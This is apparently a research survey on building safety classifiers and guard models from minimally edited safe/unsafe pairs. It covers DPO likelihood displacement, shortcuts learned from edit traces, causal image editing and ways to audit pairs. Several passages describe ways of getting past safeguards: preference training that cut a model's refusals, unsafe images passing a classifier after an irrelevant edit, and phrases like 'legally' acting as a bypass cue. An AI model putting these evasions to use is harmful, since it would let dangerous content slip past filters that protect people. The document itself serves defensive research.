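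The researchers demonstrated the effect in a very simple setting, where three small language models had to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one word preferred over another. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
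|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" in other forms, "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" in other forms, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

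When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

The cause is the same cancellation that leaves the classroom unaffected in the cigarette picture. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying that word's vector by a vector *h* that represents the text so far. Training on one pair of words pushes *h* in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, including the negation in "No" and "Never".

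For example, suppose word vectors have two features, negation and emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), so training only makes *h* less emphatic. The table shows each word's probability as *h* moves from (1, 0) to (1, −5) with the word vectors fixed.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 49.5% | 26.8% |
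| Never (rejected) | 49.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | 0.9% | 73.0% |

"No" is now far more probable than "Never", so the loss has fallen, but the model mostly answers "Yes". Training would continue, because with β at 0.1 the margin *m* is only 0.5, which corresponds to a preference probability of just 62%.

In a real model the word vectors change as well, and the answers are longer. For whole answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of risk called the CHES score. Let *H*⁺ be the sum of the model's vectors *h* at every position in the preferred answer, and *H*⁻ the same sum for the rejected one:

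CHES = *H*⁺·*H*⁻ − ‖*H*⁺‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly and that the preferred answer is more likely to lose probability.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

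### Possible repairs

One fix is to add a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer. DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) penalises the model whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model. Other variants add ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose a loss that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

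Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term. They advise developers to choose pairs whose two answers are sufficiently distinct, whereas editing is usually meant to keep the answers similar.

However, a pair with similar wording doesn't necessarily have a high CHES score. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, CHES identified the harmful training pairs, while measures based on shared words did not. Two refusals with different wording could score higher than a harmful answer and a close edit of it, if the edit greatly changes how the model represents the text. Razin and colleagues don't report a test on answers with the hazard edited out, so the risk for such pairs is uncertain.

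The image experiments don't settle whether DPO makes the preferred picture more probable. None of the three image methods that use DPO applies the plain loss to a single comparison. Park and colleagues added a term to preserve other abilities, Liu and colleagues added a second comparison under the safe prompt, and Han and colleagues rescaled the loss. Their main results also measure unsafe pictures and image quality rather than the preferred picture's probability. The corrupted images that Park and colleagues saw under attack are consistent with displacement, but other kinds of damage could also explain them.

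A developer who uses edited answers as the preferred outputs could record their probability throughout training. If it falls, fine-tuning on the edited answers alone, without paired rejected answers, would avoid the drop, because that loss decreases only when the edited answers become more probable.

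## What goes wrong when the edit changes more than the hazard?

A classifier can learn to recognise the editing instead of the harm. If every safe picture comes from an image editor and no unsafe picture does, the texture left by the editor predicts the label as well as the presence of a weapon does. Adding unedited safe pictures weakens this shortcut but doesn't reliably remove it. In theory, a better remedy is to edit some of the unsafe pictures too, leaving the hazard in place.

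Besides changes in texture, off-target changes include traces of the edit, the loss of harmless content along with the hazard, and changes that properly follow from removing the hazard.

### Edit traces

An edit trace can be a difference in length, as well as an image editor's texture or a language model's phrasing. Some traces are obvious. The *reprocessed detectrl dataset* is a revised version of a benchmark for detecting AI-written text. According to its description, 98.5% of the original benchmark's texts from Claude contain fairly simple signs of their origin, such as the opening "Sure! Here is". If a language model writes only the safe half of each pair, such an opening appears only with the label "safe".

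Human editors leave traces too. Kaushik and colleagues sorted the changes that crowd workers made to film reviews and found recurring techniques. To turn praise into criticism, workers put quotation marks around words like "deep" or wrote that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

### Lost content

When an image editor removes a gun, it may also remove the man holding it. If this happens often, men appear mostly in the unsafe pictures, and the classifier may learn to treat a man as a sign of danger, much as the sexism detectors did with the word "women". Generating a new picture from a reworded prompt can lose both the person and the place.

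The editor's own training data can cause such losses. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a collection of faces in which the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women. An editor that learns this correlation may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her look older. An editor trained on images where guns are mostly in men's hands could make a similar mistake when it removes a gun. Such errors are worse than random ones because they make the same unwanted change across many pairs.

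One way to limit the loss is to confine the edit to a small area. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edit medical images, for example to remove a pacemaker from a chest X-ray without changing the patient's anatomy. Their method uses a diffusion model. At most of the denoising steps, it compares the draft with the original and builds a mask *M*, which is 1 where the two differ enough and 0 elsewhere. It then combines them:

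new draft = *M* · draft + (1 − *M*) · original

Everything outside the mask, including texture, comes from the original. The mask doesn't remove traces inside the edited area, though, and it can block changes that should happen elsewhere in the picture.

### Changes that follow from the removal

Suppose a picture shows a burning sofa at night, with an orange glow on the walls. If the editor removes the flames, the glow should go too. A mask drawn tightly around the flames would leave the glow on the walls without a source.

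The instruction "change nothing else" can therefore mean two things. It could mean keeping every other visible feature the same, including the glow. Or it could mean keeping all the other causes the same and showing whatever would follow from them without the fire.

Pan and Bareinboim formalise the second meaning with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from the features that cause it and from background factors, which stand for everything the model leaves out. To show how a young person would look in old age, the method keeps that person's background factors, sets the age to "old", and recomputes every feature that depends on age. The hair may turn grey, but the person's gender stays the same, even if most old people in the data are men.

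This still doesn't determine a single correct picture. In one of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. If an editor has to age a young man whose hair isn't grey, those percentages alone don't establish how likely the edited picture should be to show grey hair.

- If hair colour in youth says nothing about hair colour in old age, the probability is 40%.
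- If everyone who is grey in youth stays grey, only a quarter of the others need to turn grey to reach 40% overall, so the probability is 25%.

Both models fit the data equally well, and age affects hair in both. Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled images can't settle such questions in general, even with a correct diagram of which features affect which. In their proposed method, users name the features they care about, called a care set. The method keeps changes to those features within the range the data and diagram allow and leaves other features unconstrained.

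The theorem doesn't make every edit ambiguous. In the face example, gender must stay the same because age doesn't affect it, and nobody needs a dataset to know that flames cause a glow. But the developer still has to decide what the classifier should learn from the glow:

- If the editor keeps the glow, it appears under both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it. It may then miss a fire that is just out of frame.
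- If the editor removes the glow, it always accompanies fire in the pairs, and the classifier may flag a room at sunset. Natural safe pictures with warm light would help to correct this.

Even in text, people disagree about what the smallest change is. Kaushik and colleagues gave two workers the same instructions for editing each film review. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap fell from about 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest.

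### How a trace becomes a shortcut

A small calculation shows when a classifier relies on an edit trace. It is a derivation from a simplified model, and the weights do not come from a real classifier. Let *h* be 1 if a picture contains the hazard and 0 otherwise. Let *e* be 1 if the picture has the editor's trace. The label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and least squares fits the score

score = *b* + *w*ₕ·*h* + *w*ₑ·*e*

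The table shows the weights for five cases and the average score for each type of picture. In the "noisy" rows, the classifier reads *h* with random error of variance 2/9 but always detects the trace.

| Training data | Weight on hazard | Weight on trace | Unsafe, unedited | Safe, edited | Safe, unedited | Unsafe, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
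| Pairs only, noisy | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pairs and natural safe pictures | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pairs and natural safe pictures, noisy | 0.43 | −0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| All four types of picture, noisy | 0.53 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

In the pairs, the original has *h* = 1 and *e* = 0, and the edited version has *h* = 0 and *e* = 1. Any weights with *b* + *w*ₕ = 1 and *b* + *w*ₑ = 0 fit these examples perfectly, so the data don't show whether the hazard or the trace matters. Among these solutions, minimum-norm least squares with a free intercept minimizes *w*ₕ² + *w*ₑ², which gives *w*ₕ = 1/2, *w*ₑ = −1/2 and *b* = 1/2. A natural safe picture has neither the hazard nor the trace, so it scores 0.5, halfway between the two labels.

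This tie holds only if the classifier detects the hazard perfectly. With any noise in *h*, the trace becomes the more reliable cue, and the classifier puts all its weight on it. Natural safe pictures then score 1, the same as unsafe ones. This may partly explain why Lee's image classifiers labelled so many natural safe pictures unsafe after training with only redrawn pictures as safe examples.

If natural safe pictures are added so that they, the originals and the edited versions each make up a third of the data, the only perfect fit is *w*ₕ = 1 and *w*ₑ = 0. Some safe pictures now have no edit trace, so a missing trace no longer implies danger.

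But the shortcut returns if the classifier reads the hazard with noise. A variance of 2/9 equals the variance of *h* itself in this dataset, so half of the variation in what the classifier sees is noise. Least squares then has to solve

(4/9)·*w*ₕ − (1/9)·*w*ₑ = 2/9

−(1/9)·*w*ₕ + (2/9)·*w*ₑ = −1/9

The solution is *w*ₕ = 3/7 and *w*ₑ = −2/7. Every edited picture in the training data is safe, so the trace helps correct the classifier's noisy measurement of the hazard. For noise of variance *v*, the weights are 1/(1 + 6*v*) and −3*v*/(1 + 6*v*), so the trace has the larger weight in magnitude when *v* exceeds 1/3. Subtle hazards are hard to detect, so this shortcut should be strongest for the borderline cases that edited pairs are supposed to help with.

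The resulting classifier would appear accurate on data like its training set, where edited pictures are always safe. But an unsafe picture with the editor's trace scores only 0.43 on average, below a threshold of 0.5. An attacker could get many unsafe pictures past the classifier by using the same editor to change something unimportant in them.

### Editing pictures that stay unsafe

That attack also suggests the remedy, which is to have the editor change the colour of the curtains but leave the cigarette alone, and to label the result "unsafe". When all four combinations of hazard and trace are equally common, *h* and *e* are uncorrelated, and so are the trace and the label. Least squares then gives the trace no weight, however noisy the reading of the hazard is. These edits don't create any new hazards, because the original picture was already unsafe.

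The share of edited pictures has to be the same in both classes, but the four types don't have to be equally common. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 unsafe originals, 1,000 edited safe versions and 8,000 natural safe pictures. One in nine safe pictures is edited, so adding 125 edited pictures that are still unsafe would give the unsafe class the same share. This is much less work than editing every unsafe picture a second time.

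Two earlier projects partly follow this principle. In many of the *HomeGuard* pairs, an editor produced both the dangerous and the safe room, and in Wu and Wei's probe data, Claude wrote both requests. However, using the same editor for both sides doesn't balance every cue. Some words were still more common on one side of Wu and Wei's pairs.

The remedy also depends on both kinds of edit leaving the same traces. Recolouring curtains may leave different traces from replacing a cigarette, which involves redrawing the child's fingers. If the classifier can tell the two apart, part of the shortcut remains. Replacing a harmless object of similar size would probably match the cigarette edit more closely.

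The same arithmetic applies, with the sign reversed, when the edit removes harmless content. Let *p* be 1 if a person is visible, and suppose the editor always removes the person along with the weapon. Training on pairs alone gives the weapon and the person weights of 1/2 each, so a natural safe picture of a person scores 0.5. Adding natural safe pictures helps only if they contain people, because a picture of an empty meadow, like the edited pictures, has neither a weapon nor a person.

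### Can a model tell edited text from original text?

Kaushik and colleagues worried that their models might detect which texts had been revised and treat them differently, so they trained classifiers to tell original texts from revised ones. The table shows the percentage each classifier got right. For the sentence pairs, workers had revised either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis), and two thirds of the examples were revised.

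| Classifier | Film reviews | Sentence pairs, premise revised | Sentence pairs, hypothesis revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common class | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Support vector machine | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

The revised film reviews clearly showed traces of editing, even though the human workers who revised them were told to avoid unnecessary changes. These classifiers could detect few traces in the sentence pairs, perhaps because a single sentence leaves less room for a writer's habits.

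In the film reviews, the traces did little harm because workers had edited in both directions, making positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. A revised review was therefore equally likely to have either label, and the data had all four combinations from the worked example. Safety datasets often contain edits only from unsafe to safe. If their traces were as strong as those in the film reviews, BERT could correctly label about 77% of the texts in the pairs from the traces alone.

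### When edits strengthen a shortcut

Edits in both directions can still create shortcuts if people use different words for each. In the sentence-pair collection, for example, the edits weakened one known shortcut but strengthened others.

The edits weakened the shortcut of guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. In part of the collection, workers changed only the premise, so the same hypothesis appeared under all three labels. Kaushik and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone. It scored 60.2% on ordinary test pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% when most of the 8,300 were edited. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%.

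In ordinary data, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" usually contradicts the premise, and Joshi and He found that this was true even more often in the edited data. When workers turned a hypothesis that followed from the premise into one that contradicted it, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Adding it is a quick way to make the change, and the model can then use the word as a shortcut for guessing the label.

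Joshi and He then tested models on examples where this guess fails. One test added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Models trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%, and those trained on the same amount of edited data scored 49.6%. The other test used MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the scores were 63.3% and 55.7%. Results varied by up to about five points between runs, but the gap was similar on both tests.

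Joshi and He report that the edits also strengthened a second shortcut in the data. A hypothesis that shares more than 90% of its words with the premise usually follows from it, and this was true even more often after the edits. The effect on trained models is unknown, because models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on a test where the overlap is misleading, which leaves little room to see a difference.

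An editor might make a harmful request harmless by adding "legally" or "with permission". The edit and its new label are both correct. But if thousands of edits use the same phrase, the guard model may learn to treat it as a sign that a request is harmless, and anyone could then add it to a harmful request. To prevent this, the training data also needs harmful requests that contain the phrase. Balancing the number of edited texts in each class wouldn't be enough.

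### Have safety classifiers learned an editor's trace?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether edited pairs teach a safety classifier to recognise traces left by an image editor or a language model, but related evidence makes this plausible.

The closest case is the early version of HaloGuard, which treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger after training on data in which only the harmful prompts had been translated. The fault has the same structure, because one processing step was applied to only one class, although translation doesn't remove a hazard. The developers then translated the harmless prompts too, which resembles the remedy in the worked example.

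Safety classifiers also seem to learn where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe can label prompts from those single-label datasets correctly just by recognising the source, as it could with one-directional pairs by recognising the editor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from familiar datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

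To see what the probes relied on, Fomin split the model's activations into many features that ideally each represent one concept. For each feature, he compared its weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out each dataset, and kept the lowest ratio:

retention = minimum over datasets of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever datasets are included, while one with a retention far below 1 or negative is useful only because of a particular dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

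But when Fomin tried to remove information about the source from the activations, the gap remained. It also appeared on datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. The study shows that probes can use information about the source, but a classifier might still do badly on new sources even if a developer removed every trace of the edits.

Training on text from a language model also changes a classifier in detectable ways. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, presents methods for detecting whether a classifier's training data included such text. One method needs only the classifier's responses to 200 queries and was about 87% accurate on average. That accuracy doesn't show that the classifiers used the text's style as a sign of either class.

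*UnsafeBench* (2024) shows that editing an image can make a classifier miss a hazard that is still there. The researchers took unsafe photographs that existing classifiers had recognised and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them in artistic styles. People then removed any versions in which the content had changed. The classifiers did worse on the redrawn versions. Because they had been trained only on real photographs, they can't have learned to associate editing with safety, so an unfamiliar style is enough to cause some misses. The researchers also note that it is debatable whether an unsafe scene is still unsafe as a painting.

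*SafetyPairs* reports more reassuring results. Training with edited pictures improved Helbling and colleagues' probes on unedited pictures, so any harm from learning traces of the editing did not outweigh the benefit of the pairs. But the test included no edited pictures that were still unsafe, and the worked example predicts the most serious errors on those.

Weng and colleagues describe a design that could provide the missing test. To check whether a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, they build three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples have the shortcut. They then add or remove the shortcut in the test pictures and measure how much each classifier's confidence changes. If confidence changes more in the classifiers trained on more biased data, that is evidence that they learned the shortcut.

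A safety version of the experiment could use three training sets in which all, three quarters or half of the edited pictures are safe. Each set would also contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe natural pictures. The researchers would then run unsafe test pictures through the editor without removing the hazard. Scores might fall for all three classifiers because the style is unfamiliar or the editor has blurred a detail. If they fell furthest for the classifier whose edited training pictures were all safe, that classifier would have learned to treat the editor's trace as a sign of safety.

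## How can edited pairs be checked before training?

People can usually see whether an edit has removed the hazard, but they are worse at noticing what else it changed. Small changes that recur across thousands of pairs show up only when someone compares whole batches. Inspecting the pairs can't show whether training on them will help, so the last check is to train a small model on them and test it on natural inputs.

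### Is the hazard gone?

People are best placed to judge whether an edited example is still harmful, because the answer depends on the policy. They should see the edited version without the original, since a picture of an attack with a baseball bat can look mild next to one of the same attack with a knife.

Annotators also make mistakes. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, had professional annotators match each of 34,820 generated pictures to one of two captions that differed in a single noun. Three annotators judged a tenth of the pictures, and their agreement was strong (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the researchers examined 100 apparent mismatches and attributed 15 to annotator error.

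Classifiers can check every pair with little effort. They work best for concrete hazards such as nudity, but they may have the same fault the pairs are meant to correct, such as treating the word "women" as a sign of sexism.

Narrow factual questions, like those in *SafetyPairs*, can confirm that the editor followed the instruction but not that the result is safe. Asking many questions also means rejecting more good edits. If an edit must pass five questions, and a model answers each correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, it will reject 23% of perfect edits.

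### Did anything else change?

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, warn that reading rewritten texts works well for confirming the intended change but less well for catching unintended ones. They told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, but it usually corrected typos as well. In one case, they told it to make a reply more positive. The original reply asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", but GPT-4o's version explained the service instead.

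A reviewer would spot the second change at once. The first, like an added "legally", looks harmless in any single pair and matters only because it recurs across pairs. Factual questions reveal it only if someone thought to ask about it. Word counts, like those Wu and Wei kept for their probe data, reveal recurring words but not recurring changes in tone or image texture.

Reversing the edit gives a broader check. If the first rewrite changed only the intended attribute, a second rewrite that restores it should bring back the original spread of scores from any model that rates the texts. When Reber and colleagues rewrote chatbot replies twice in this way, the scores shifted, so something else had changed. This check can catch unintended changes without anyone having to guess what they are, but it misses changes that don't affect the scores.

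### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

Reber and colleagues developed double rewriting to measure how much a given attribute of a chatbot's response, such as length or a positive tone, raises its score from a reward model. Reward models score a chatbot's responses and often guide its training.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Comparing each response with a rewrite removes many of those differences but adds the rewriter's habits to one side. RATE therefore compares two rewritten texts:

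1. Take a response *y* that has the attribute, and have a language model rewrite it without the attribute. Call the result Re(*y*, 0).
2. Have the model rewrite that text to put the attribute back, which gives Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1).
3. Subtract the reward *R* of the first rewrite from the reward of the second.

For a response that has the attribute, the difference is

δ = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

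For a response that lacks it, the model adds the attribute first and then removes it:

δ = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

The average of δ over all responses is the estimated effect of the attribute.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows one review with typos in 30% of its words.

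| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos. Across the dataset, the bias of the simpler methods grew as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

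The proof that the method works makes two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution whether it adds the attribute or removes it. In Reber and colleagues' formal version, these changes also don't depend on how the input was written, so a text rewritten twice has no more of them than a text rewritten once. The second assumption is that the reward is the sum of one part for the unintended changes and another for everything else. The part for unintended changes then has the same expected value on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If both assumptions hold, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* for *n* responses.

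On real reward models, simply comparing averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reward models' well-known preference for long answers may therefore be largely an artefact of how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### What double rewriting would mean for training pairs

Reber and colleagues use the method to study reward models that are already trained. Applying it to training data is an inference from their argument, and their experiments don't test it.

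A developer could have a language model remove the hazard from an unsafe request, and then have the same model put it back. The developer would use the first rewrite as the safe example and the second as the unsafe one, leaving the original out of the pair. If the first assumption holds, the model's writing habits are equally common under both labels, so a classifier can't use them to predict the label. The second assumption isn't needed, because it only concerns how a reward model combines features.

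The first assumption is likely to fail for words that a rewriter adds in only one direction of the edit. It may add "with permission" when it removes a harmful purpose, but the phrase isn't needed when it restores one. With images, if repeated edits degrade quality, as Lee suspected, the picture with the restored hazard will look worse than the safe one, and a classifier could learn to treat the degradation as a sign of danger.

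Putting the hazard back also means producing new harmful material. Balancing edits across both labels avoids this.

### Why a changed verdict doesn't prove a good edit

A developer might accept an edit once a classifier's label changes from unsafe to safe, and use a second classifier to confirm the change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) explains that even this check can fail, because some patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data without changing what the picture shows.

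The researchers support the argument with sample pictures and don't directly measure how often it happens. The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. An older editing method called SCE often added masks and odd textures to the faces, yet for 96.5% of the photographs it produced an edit that changed the outputs of both the target classifier and a separately trained imitation of it. The figure for the researchers' own method, DiDAE, was 58.9%.

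Another of their experiments gives a rough measure of how often an edit changes a classifier's verdict without making the intended change. The classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, and the edits were meant to add or remove a jet of water. The verdict changed for 109 of the edited pictures. In 92 of these, the measured strength of the water-jet feature had also moved in the intended direction. In the other 17, about one in six, it had not.

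Bender and colleagues judge edits mainly by whether they make a student model more accurate. They generate edits that change the student's prediction, and a teacher, either a person or a more reliable model, picks out those that altered only a shortcut, such as the background. They then add these pictures to the training data with their original labels, train the student further, and test it on real pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

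The resulting score, called Gain, is roughly the percentage of the student's remaining errors that the training removes. In one case, accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, a Gain of 16.3. On the hair task, DiDAE's edits gave an average Gain of 35.5 over four runs, and SCE's gave 23.4 in a single run, although SCE had changed far more verdicts. On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, SCE scored higher on both measures.

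Unlike these edits, safety pairs change the label. Bender and colleagues argue that a meaningless edit teaches their student nothing. In a safety pair, the same edit would change the texture but leave the hazard in place, and the result would be labeled "safe", so the student could learn to associate that texture with safety. A test on natural inputs would still reveal the damage, but not which pairs caused it. Bender and colleagues call Gain coarse and dependent on the teacher.

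### Is strict filtering worth the effort?

*COCO-Counterfactuals* offers some evidence that edited pairs don't always show the intended difference. Stable Diffusion drew each pair of pictures from two captions that differed in one noun, such as a child holding a remote and a child holding a toy. Annotators matched only 73% of the pictures to the right caption.

Le and colleagues then trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, on a mix of real photographs and generated pictures. They tested it on a separate collection of photographs and averaged six measures of how often it found the right match.

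| Generated pictures in training | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.06 |
| Unfiltered | 20,894 | 89.53 |
| Only those the annotators matched correctly | 20,385 | 89.36 |

Removing the mismatches didn't help, but the generated pictures added less than half a point in the first place, so filtering had little benefit to increase. The first row also used far fewer pictures in total.

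Many of the mismatches were still usable. In 15 of the 100 that the researchers examined, both captions fitted, for example because a girl is also a kid. In others, the picture lacked a detail that had nothing to do with the edit. In one pair, the edit moved a cat from a kitchen to a field, as intended, but the picture lacked the eating tray that both captions mentioned.

Failed flips in safety data are less forgiving. A slightly wrong caption still tells CLIP a good deal about a picture, while a failed flip reverses the only label there is. If a fraction *f* of the edited versions still contain the hazard, then for every 100 unsafe originals there are 100·*f* equally hazardous examples with the label "safe". A well-calibrated classifier that sees nothing but the hazard would score it at

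1/(1 + *f*)

If *f* is 10%, the score is 0.91, which is still above most thresholds. If *f* is 80%, roughly the error rate of Polyjuice and Flan-T5, the score is 0.56, and a guard model set to raise few false alarms might miss the hazard. Failed flips therefore do the most harm when concentrated in one kind of hazard.

Filtering skews the mix of subjects in the data, because pictures of some subjects fail more often than others. When the changed noun referred to people, annotators failed to match about 45% of the pictures, compared with 27% overall. Discarding every mismatch would cut the share of such pictures from 11.8% to 8.8%. The *SafetyPairs* filters may similarly reduce the share of the hardest hazards.

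Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, set out explicit rules for discarding pairs. (The authors of *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* are a different group.) Their system, SafeDIG, rewrites each harmful image prompt as a safe one that keeps the subject, scene, style, lighting and composition. It discards a pair if the safe prompt

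- still contains unsafe content,
- introduces a different category of harm, or
- changes the main content unrelated to safety.

The first rule removes pairs in which the edit failed to flip the label. The second catches an edit that replaces a gun with a cigarette, which would pass a check for weapons alone. The third limits changes to anything other than the harmful content, but the word "main" still allows small ones.

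SafeDIG uses these pairs to steer an image generator away from unsafe pictures rather than to train a classifier. It subtracts the generator's activations for the harmful prompt from those for the safe prompt and learns how to steer from the differences. On the generator FLUX.1 Dev, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 24.7% to 11.5%. No ablation removes the discard rules, so how much they contribute is unknown. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the differences don't perfectly isolate safety, even though the edits are minimal.

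### A worked audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 unsafe chatbot requests and a safe version of each written by a language model. The counts in this example audit are invented.

The audit starts with failed flips, which are edited requests that are still unsafe. Two reviewers check every edited request against the policy, without seeing the original, and find 90 of them. The last column applies the formula above.

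| Hazard in the original | Pairs | Failed flips | Failure rate | Score for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named weapon or drug | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.98 |
| A harmful purpose stated outright | 300 | 20 | 7% | 0.94 |
| A harmful purpose only implied | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.77 |

The overall failure rate is 9%, but it is 30% for pairs in which the purpose is implied. Deleting the failed pairs would reduce that group from 20% of the pairs to 15%, so the developer sends all 90 failed pairs back to be edited again and reviews them until they pass.

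Next, the developer tests whether a classifier can recognise the editing. The developer takes 400 edited requests and 400 natural safe requests on similar topics, trains a classifier on half of each group, and tests it on the rest. The test doesn't use the original requests because they are all unsafe, so a classifier could pick out the edited ones just by detecting that the hazard is missing.

The classifier gets 344 of the 400 test requests right, or 86%, where guessing would get about half. Its strongest cue is the word "legally", which appears in 30% of the edited requests and 2% of the natural ones. The developer has the language model rephrase most of those edits and adds unsafe requests that contain the word. A new classifier gets 232 right, or 58%. Guessing would rarely exceed 55% on a test of this size, so a weak trace of the editing may remain, although differences in topic could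 also explain the result.

The final test checks whether the remaining trace matters. The developer trains three small guard models, each on the same 1,000 unsafe originals and 1,000 safe requests. The safe requests are either all natural or half natural and half edited. The developer sets each model's threshold so that it flags 1% of ordinary safe requests. The test includes natural safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, taken from a source not used in the training data.

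| Safe half of the training data | New edited requests flagged, out of 200 | Natural look-alikes flagged, out of 500 | New unsafe requests caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 80 | 150 | 350 |
| Natural and unchecked edits | 6 | 140 | 310 |
| Natural and checked edits | 16 | 90 | 345 |

The model trained on unchecked edits barely reduces false alarms on natural look-alikes, and it misses 40 more unsafe requests than the model trained without edits. It scores best on edited requests because it has mostly learned to recognise the editor's changes. Training on checked edits prevents 60 false alarms on the look-alikes. The model then misses five more unsafe requests, which is few enough to be chance.

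Given these numbers, the developer should use the checked pairs. If the developer revises the edits again after seeing the results, the next round needs new look-alikes, because the revisions may be fitted to the old ones.
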